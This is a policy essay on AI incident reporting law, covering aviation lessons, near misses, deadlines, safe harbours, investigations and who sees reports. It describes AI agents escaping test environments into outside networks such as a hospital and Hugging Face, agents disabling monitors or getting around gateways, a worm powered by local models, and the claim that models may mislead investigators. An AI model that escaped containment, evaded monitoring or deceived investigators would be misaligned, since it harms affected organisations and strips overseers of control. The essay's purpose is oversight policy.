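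A reporting system can have good coverage without a mandate. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, even though reporting them is voluntary. But a pilot who hits a goose has done nothing wrong and has no reason to hide it, whereas an AI company does have a reason to hide that its agent has broken into a hospital's computer network.

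### Did reporting make flying safe?

People who want AI incident reporting often point to aviation, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents to the government, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can also voluntarily send confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

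The confidential aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it for the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. Wei and Heim say the system regularly produces feedback on hazards and has revealed information no other source had.

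The best argument that such reports save lives comes from the crash that prompted the system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. A shared system might well have prevented the crash.

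That doesn't show how much of aviation's later improvement came from reporting. After the same crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, so the alarms and the reporting system arrived at almost the same time. Jet engines were already more reliable than the piston engines they had replaced, and better crew training and collision-avoidance equipment followed. No comparable country's airlines made all the other changes without also adopting reporting, so nobody can isolate its effect. The number of confidential reports doesn't help either, since it depends on how willing people are to write them.

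Reporting probably made aviation safer, partly because engineers and trainers learned from it which problems to fix. But the evidence falls well short of showing that it caused most of the improvement.

American railways tried to copy the confidential system, also with NASA running it, but had much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. With so few participants, this is poor evidence about whether near-miss reports prevent rail accidents, but it does show that a respected host and a promise of confidentiality are not enough to make companies join.

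Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. The companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and they have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. AI incidents can also happen in any industry that uses a model, while aviation incidents mostly involve a small group of specialists who share a vocabulary.

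On the other hand, the TWA crash has a fairly close parallel in AI, since competing developers may have the same flaw in their test environments. If they knew about the flaw, they could fix it within days, because software is usually easier to change than an airliner.

The state AI acts, however, resemble aviation's mandatory accident reporting rather than its confidential system, and they lack an independent board to investigate what went wrong. The FAA's confidential system owes much of its success to keeping candid accounts away from the people who impose penalties, but Illinois sends every report to the attorney general.

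## What should a reporting law cover, and who should see the reports?

What a reporting law should cover, and who should see the reports, depends on what the government wants them for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting rules to public purposes. AI reporting rules need the same approach. Officials trying to stop an attack in progress need a report within hours, but it can be a few sentences long. If the purpose is to help other developers learn from an incident, the report can take weeks but has to explain the cause. California's act relies mainly on one short report, which can arrive too late to help stop an attack and doesn't have to explain the cause.

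GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, responds to the summer's break-ins with seven recommendations. Current law meets few of them.

| Recommendation | How far the state acts and EU rules go |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The state acts cover one kind of harmless event, a model's deception of its developer; the EU Code treats near misses mainly as background |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The state acts do, usually only after an injury; the EU position on unreleased models is unclear |
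| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | No such duty |
| Require more reliable agent attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did something | No such duty |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The EU Code requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years; the state acts have no equivalent |
| Pilot safe harbours | The EU Code treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing, but gives no immunity |
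| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | EU reports must cover corrective measures; developers have no routine duty to share lessons |

### Near misses and in-house tests

If a nurse catches the wrong dose that Larkfield's agent ordered, California does not require Larkfield to report it, even though the flaw in Larkfield's test environment is the same as if the patient had fallen ill. Whether anyone gets hurt is a matter of luck, and other developers could learn as much from the near miss as from the injury.

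*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that the state acts require developers to draw conclusions too early. To decide whether a harmless episode is reportable, a developer must determine whether its model deceived anyone and whether catastrophic risk rose. Answering those questions often requires the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Their examples are surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures.

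The main opposition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warns that broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Its members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in keeping the list of reportable incidents short, but the worry is still reasonable.

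The number of reports may be manageable. At the 300-to-one ratio that Wei and Heim cite, ten harmful AI incidents a year would mean about 3,000 near misses. If each report took an hour to read, two full-time analysts could read nearly all of them. Since an agent can repeat the same failed action many times, the rule should require one report per flaw, with a count of the attempts.

Vagueness is harder to deal with, and Arnold and Llerena's test suffers from it. The test depends on whether behaviour was "unexpected", and a company can nearly always find an engineer who expected it. A list of checkable facts would work better: an agent entered an outside system without permission, somebody copied model weights without permission, or an agent disabled a monitor. The list would go out of date, which is a good reason to give an agency the limited rulemaking power that Arnold and Llerena recommend.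 They also suggest matching the trigger to the reporting burden, with short forms for a wide range of events and long ones for a few, which answers much of the Forum's objection.

Events during testing matter because developers are often the first users of their own most capable models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. But testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report every failed test might test less. The rule could exempt behaviour that a test was meant to provoke, as long as it stayed inside the test. For example, if Larkfield's agent broke into a mock hospital during a hacking test, no report would be needed, but a break-in at a real hospital during the same test would have to be reported.

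Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem in threat filings. If the law requires a company to report its risk assessments but sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to assess less. California's internal-use summaries have this problem. Regular filings with minimum contents would fix it and spare developers a rush of paperwork before each release.

California may soon require reports of more kinds of incidents. Governor Newsom's November recommendations include expanded incident reporting, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

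### Sorting what arrives

Triage, or sorting reports by urgency, matters more when the reporting trigger is wider. Carnegie's November report *Trust but Verify* (lead author Scott Singer) lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to review developers' incident reports but doesn't set an order of priority.

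In their federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to score the severity of both incidents and near misses, but leave the severity scores themselves for future work. The two factors they name are what the agent did and how badly it affected systems inside or outside the company. A state office also needs to consider whether the same thing could happen at another developer. Based on these three factors, the office should phone the hospital about an altered medication schedule. If there is a flaw in test software that several developers use, it should warn them the same day, even if nobody has been hurt. An odd edit to an internal log can wait, but the office should keep the report where analysts can compare it with later ones.

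A form's design can make reports more useful to analysts. CISA revised its cyber incident form in November to cut duplicate questions and to help analysts set priorities and spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). California's AI form, by contrast, relies on a short plain-language description, which analysts can't easily compare across companies.

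Even a good analyst will missort some reports. Suppose ten of 3,000 reports reveal a serious flaw, and on first reading the analyst flags 90% of those ten and 5% of the rest. That makes nine important reports and about 150 unimportant ones. A small team could study these roughly 159 reports closely. It should also search the unflagged reports whenever a new incident looks familiar, because they include the important one the analyst missed.

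A reporting law works only if the people who read the reports can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond, and that governments should develop both together.

### What a fast report can contain

Suppose that at noon on 10 March 2027 Larkfield first has good reason to believe its agent injured the hospital patient, and that it confirms this two days later. The table shows roughly what Larkfield could report by each deadline.

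| Report | What Larkfield could include | What it probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours: noon on 11 March | The hospital's name, the patient's illness, whether the suspected agent is still running, a phone number | Proof that its agent was responsible; a list of other victims |
| 72 hours: noon on 13 March | Confirmation, the model involved, the likely way out of the test environment, other systems known to be affected | A reliable explanation of why the agent did it |
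| 15 days: 25 March | A reconstruction of the agent's actions, the safeguards that failed, a proposed repair | Evidence that the repair works; an independent check of the cause |

The Frontier Model Forum argues that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports if they assume a company has already found the root cause. OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face break-in gives this objection some support, because it contained two mistakes and only one had come to light within 15 days.

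A first report doesn't have to explain the incident. Where a full report would interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident or officials ask for one. They think many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, can have fairly relaxed deadlines. That is fine for the full report, but the notice should still be quick, because on the first day the company and the state may not know whether an agent is still inside somebody's network.

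The three deadlines can coexist because they serve different purposes. The 24-hour notice lets people protect themselves, the 72-hour report lets officials warn other developers, and the 15-day report gives investigators a place to start. Larkfield should be able to withdraw a false alarm without penalty, but should have to correct a report that turns out to be wrong. California leaves corrections optional, so officials may never see most of what a company learns after it files.

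### Safe harbours

A candid report can hurt the company that writes it. Suppose Larkfield faces a $20 million lawsuit over the hospital accident, and a candid report would raise its chance of losing from 10% to 40%. The report would cost it 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million on average. California can fine it at most $1 million for failing to report, and only if the state finds out. If the state discovers one hidden incident in four, the fine would have to exceed $24 million for hiding the incident to cost more than reporting it.

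Real companies also worry about their reputations, and some would report anyway. To get candid reports from the others, a legislature has to either penalise silence or reduce the risks of reporting honestly. Kara recommends testing the second approach with pilot safe harbours. In their abstract on the IAPS website, Kolt and co-authors suggest combining the two by protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in reporting, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

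Safe harbours can also let companies escape responsibility. If reporting removed Larkfield's liability, the injured patient would bear the loss so that others could learn from the incident. A careless developer could even rely on filing a report to avoid paying for harm it caused.

A safe harbour can avoid this by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. The patient's lawyer couldn't quote Larkfield's report in court, but could still use the hospital's records and seek Larkfield's logs. Moran's federal bill does something similar for lawsuits, but it limits regulators too much, because an official who reads about the same flaw three times should be able to require a repair.

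The patient still needs to know that an AI agent was involved. A company should therefore get the protection only if it has told the people it harmed and should lose it if the report is late or misleading. California's exemption from public records requests doesn't provide the same protection, because an exempt report could still be used in court.

A pilot would need a better measure of success than the number of reports. One option is to take the incidents that outsiders discover and measure what share the company had already reported. If that share rises, companies are probably hiding less.

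### Who investigates

A developer can investigate an incident faster than anyone else because it has the logs and its engineers know the system, but it also decides what to examine. Kara notes that voluntary investigations of this year's incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

Arnold and Llerena's example questions include how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether staff had seen anything similar before, and when the company plans to restart and with what protections. Some honest answers would embarrass the developer. California's form includes none of these questions.

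Kara would limit compulsory independent investigations to sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which seems right because few people can do this work. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and the pitfalls of the job, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An obvious pitfall is that evaluators may be lenient with a developer they depend on for their next contract.

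California's governor has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. After a serious incident, the state could choose an investigator from the registry and charge the developer for the investigation. It should also protect investigators who report unfavourable findings. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the act doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation.

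An AI involved in an incident may also give an unreliable account of it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods for minimising this. If they are right, investigators shouldn't give much weight to a model's explanation of its own behaviour, and they need records that the model couldn't edit.

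That strengthens Kara's case for specifying which data developers must keep. At a minimum, the list should include network logs, the agents' instructions and messages, the settings of the test environment and the exact version of the model. Storage would cost little, because if 1,200 agents each produced ten megabytes of text, the total would be 12 gigabytes, and a copy of the model would add only a couple of terabytes. Security and privacy are better objections than cost, since a preserved model is another copy that could be stolen, and logs from a hospital break-in may contain patients' records. A law could require developers to seal the files and delete them after a fixed period.

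Investigators also need to know whose agent it was, which Hugging Face didn't know at first. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA suggests sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, and setting up a channel for reports from affected outsiders. A hospital could then send developers the time and source of an intrusion, and each developer could search its gateway logs for a match. The search won't work when an agent has found a way around the gateway, so it will miss some of the worst cases.

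The last step is to make sure the company fixes the problem. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after the company resumed testing. Kara wants developers to write repair plans and officials to check that the developers carry them out. Requiring approval for every restart would leave officials making engineering decisions they may not understand. Larkfield could instead file its plan and wait a few days before restarting, so that the state has time to object.

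### Who should see the reports

Developers have good reasons to want secrecy. A detailed report might describe a valuable training method, and a collection of reports from every frontier developer would show a spy which controls fail and how. But if only Larkfield knows about a flaw, its competitors can repeat the accident. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, companies keep making the same mistakes because nobody maintains a collective memory of AI failures. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics of SB 53 also complain that its transparency measures stop short of full public visibility.

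A law can resolve much of this conflict by giving each reader only the information they need. The hospital needs to know at once what the agent touched. Other developers need a description of the flaw and the repair within days, but not Larkfield's name. The public needs the name, the date, the kind of harm and whether Larkfield has fixed the problem, but not the method of escape. Only the investigator needs the full logs, and can read them at Larkfield's offices. The state's archive would hold a few pages per incident, with no instructions for an attack.

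Naming the company could still discourage it from reporting. That justifies delaying publication until the repair is finished, but not withholding the name permanently, especially since readers will often guess it. Trade secrets are harder to handle. Publishing the fact that a test server could reach the internet reveals very little, but sometimes the lesson can't be explained without revealing a new training technique. In those cases the state should keep the details confidential and tell other developers only what to test for.

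Developers already share some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a sharing agreement since March 2025, and may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes. The Forum says this sharing has led to concrete improvements, but its brief gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing has achieved.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. A law could promise that sharing will never create a new duty, as long as sharing doesn't cancel an existing one. If it did, Larkfield could tell five competitors about the hospital without telling the government.

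Governments also need to share reports with each other. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report has little value if the office that receives it has no power to act on it. They find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, which are among the most likely to contain information about national security. They point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows exchanges with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, so circulating summaries and releasing the originals on request would be safer.

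They also defend public discussion, because outside experts asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in. Those experts could ask them only because two companies had published what they knew.

### Open models, agents and deployers

The state acts cover companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang argue that this misses much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer can't see what happens to it. Matias and Zhang also note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

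They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it, and would spread reporting duties across the whole supply chain. (Their summary of New York's act mentions regular audits, which the March amendments removed, but the argument about scope doesn't depend on that.)

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) defends the state acts' approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and for basing rules on demonstrated risks. It also warns that even the current filings could become a formality, and that differing definitions across states will burden developers.

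The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bailey's argument is about rules that prescribe how companies should build AI, and a duty to report an accident doesn't prescribe that. Anyone who wants rules based on demonstrated risks also needs somebody to report the risks demonstrated by small models and agents. The real difficulty is cost, because a two-person company that sells a booking agent can't afford a compliance team as Larkfield can.

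The Reason Foundation also makes one of the better arguments against relying on compute. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match today's 10^26-operation model in four years with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the new model would fall outside the law. Matias and Zhang's criteria track danger more closely, but companies could keep disputing how autonomous an agent is.

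A legislature can use different tests for threat filings and incident reports. Training compute is a reasonable basis for threat filings, because a developer can calculate it in advance. The size of the model hardly matters once an agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems, so an incident duty could apply to any business whose AI seriously injures someone or enters another organisation's systems without permission. To limit compliance costs, the law could let a small deployer send a short notice to the developer, which would then file the report. If the model was open and no developer could see what had happened, the deployer would file the report itself.

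Criminals still won't report their own worms, so officials will have to hear about those attacks from victims, through a channel that anyone can use. CSET recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from citizens, including journalists and watchdog groups. Matias and Zhang also want infrastructure that makes reporting easier, common standards for reports, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

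CalMatters reports that some critics complain SB 53 ignores disinformation, discrimination, environmental damage and the systems governments use to score people for benefits or fraud. Mandatory reporting may well be justified for these problems, but California's emergency office is a poor place to send the reports. Someone who loses benefits because of a faulty score, for example, needs a body that can reverse the decision.
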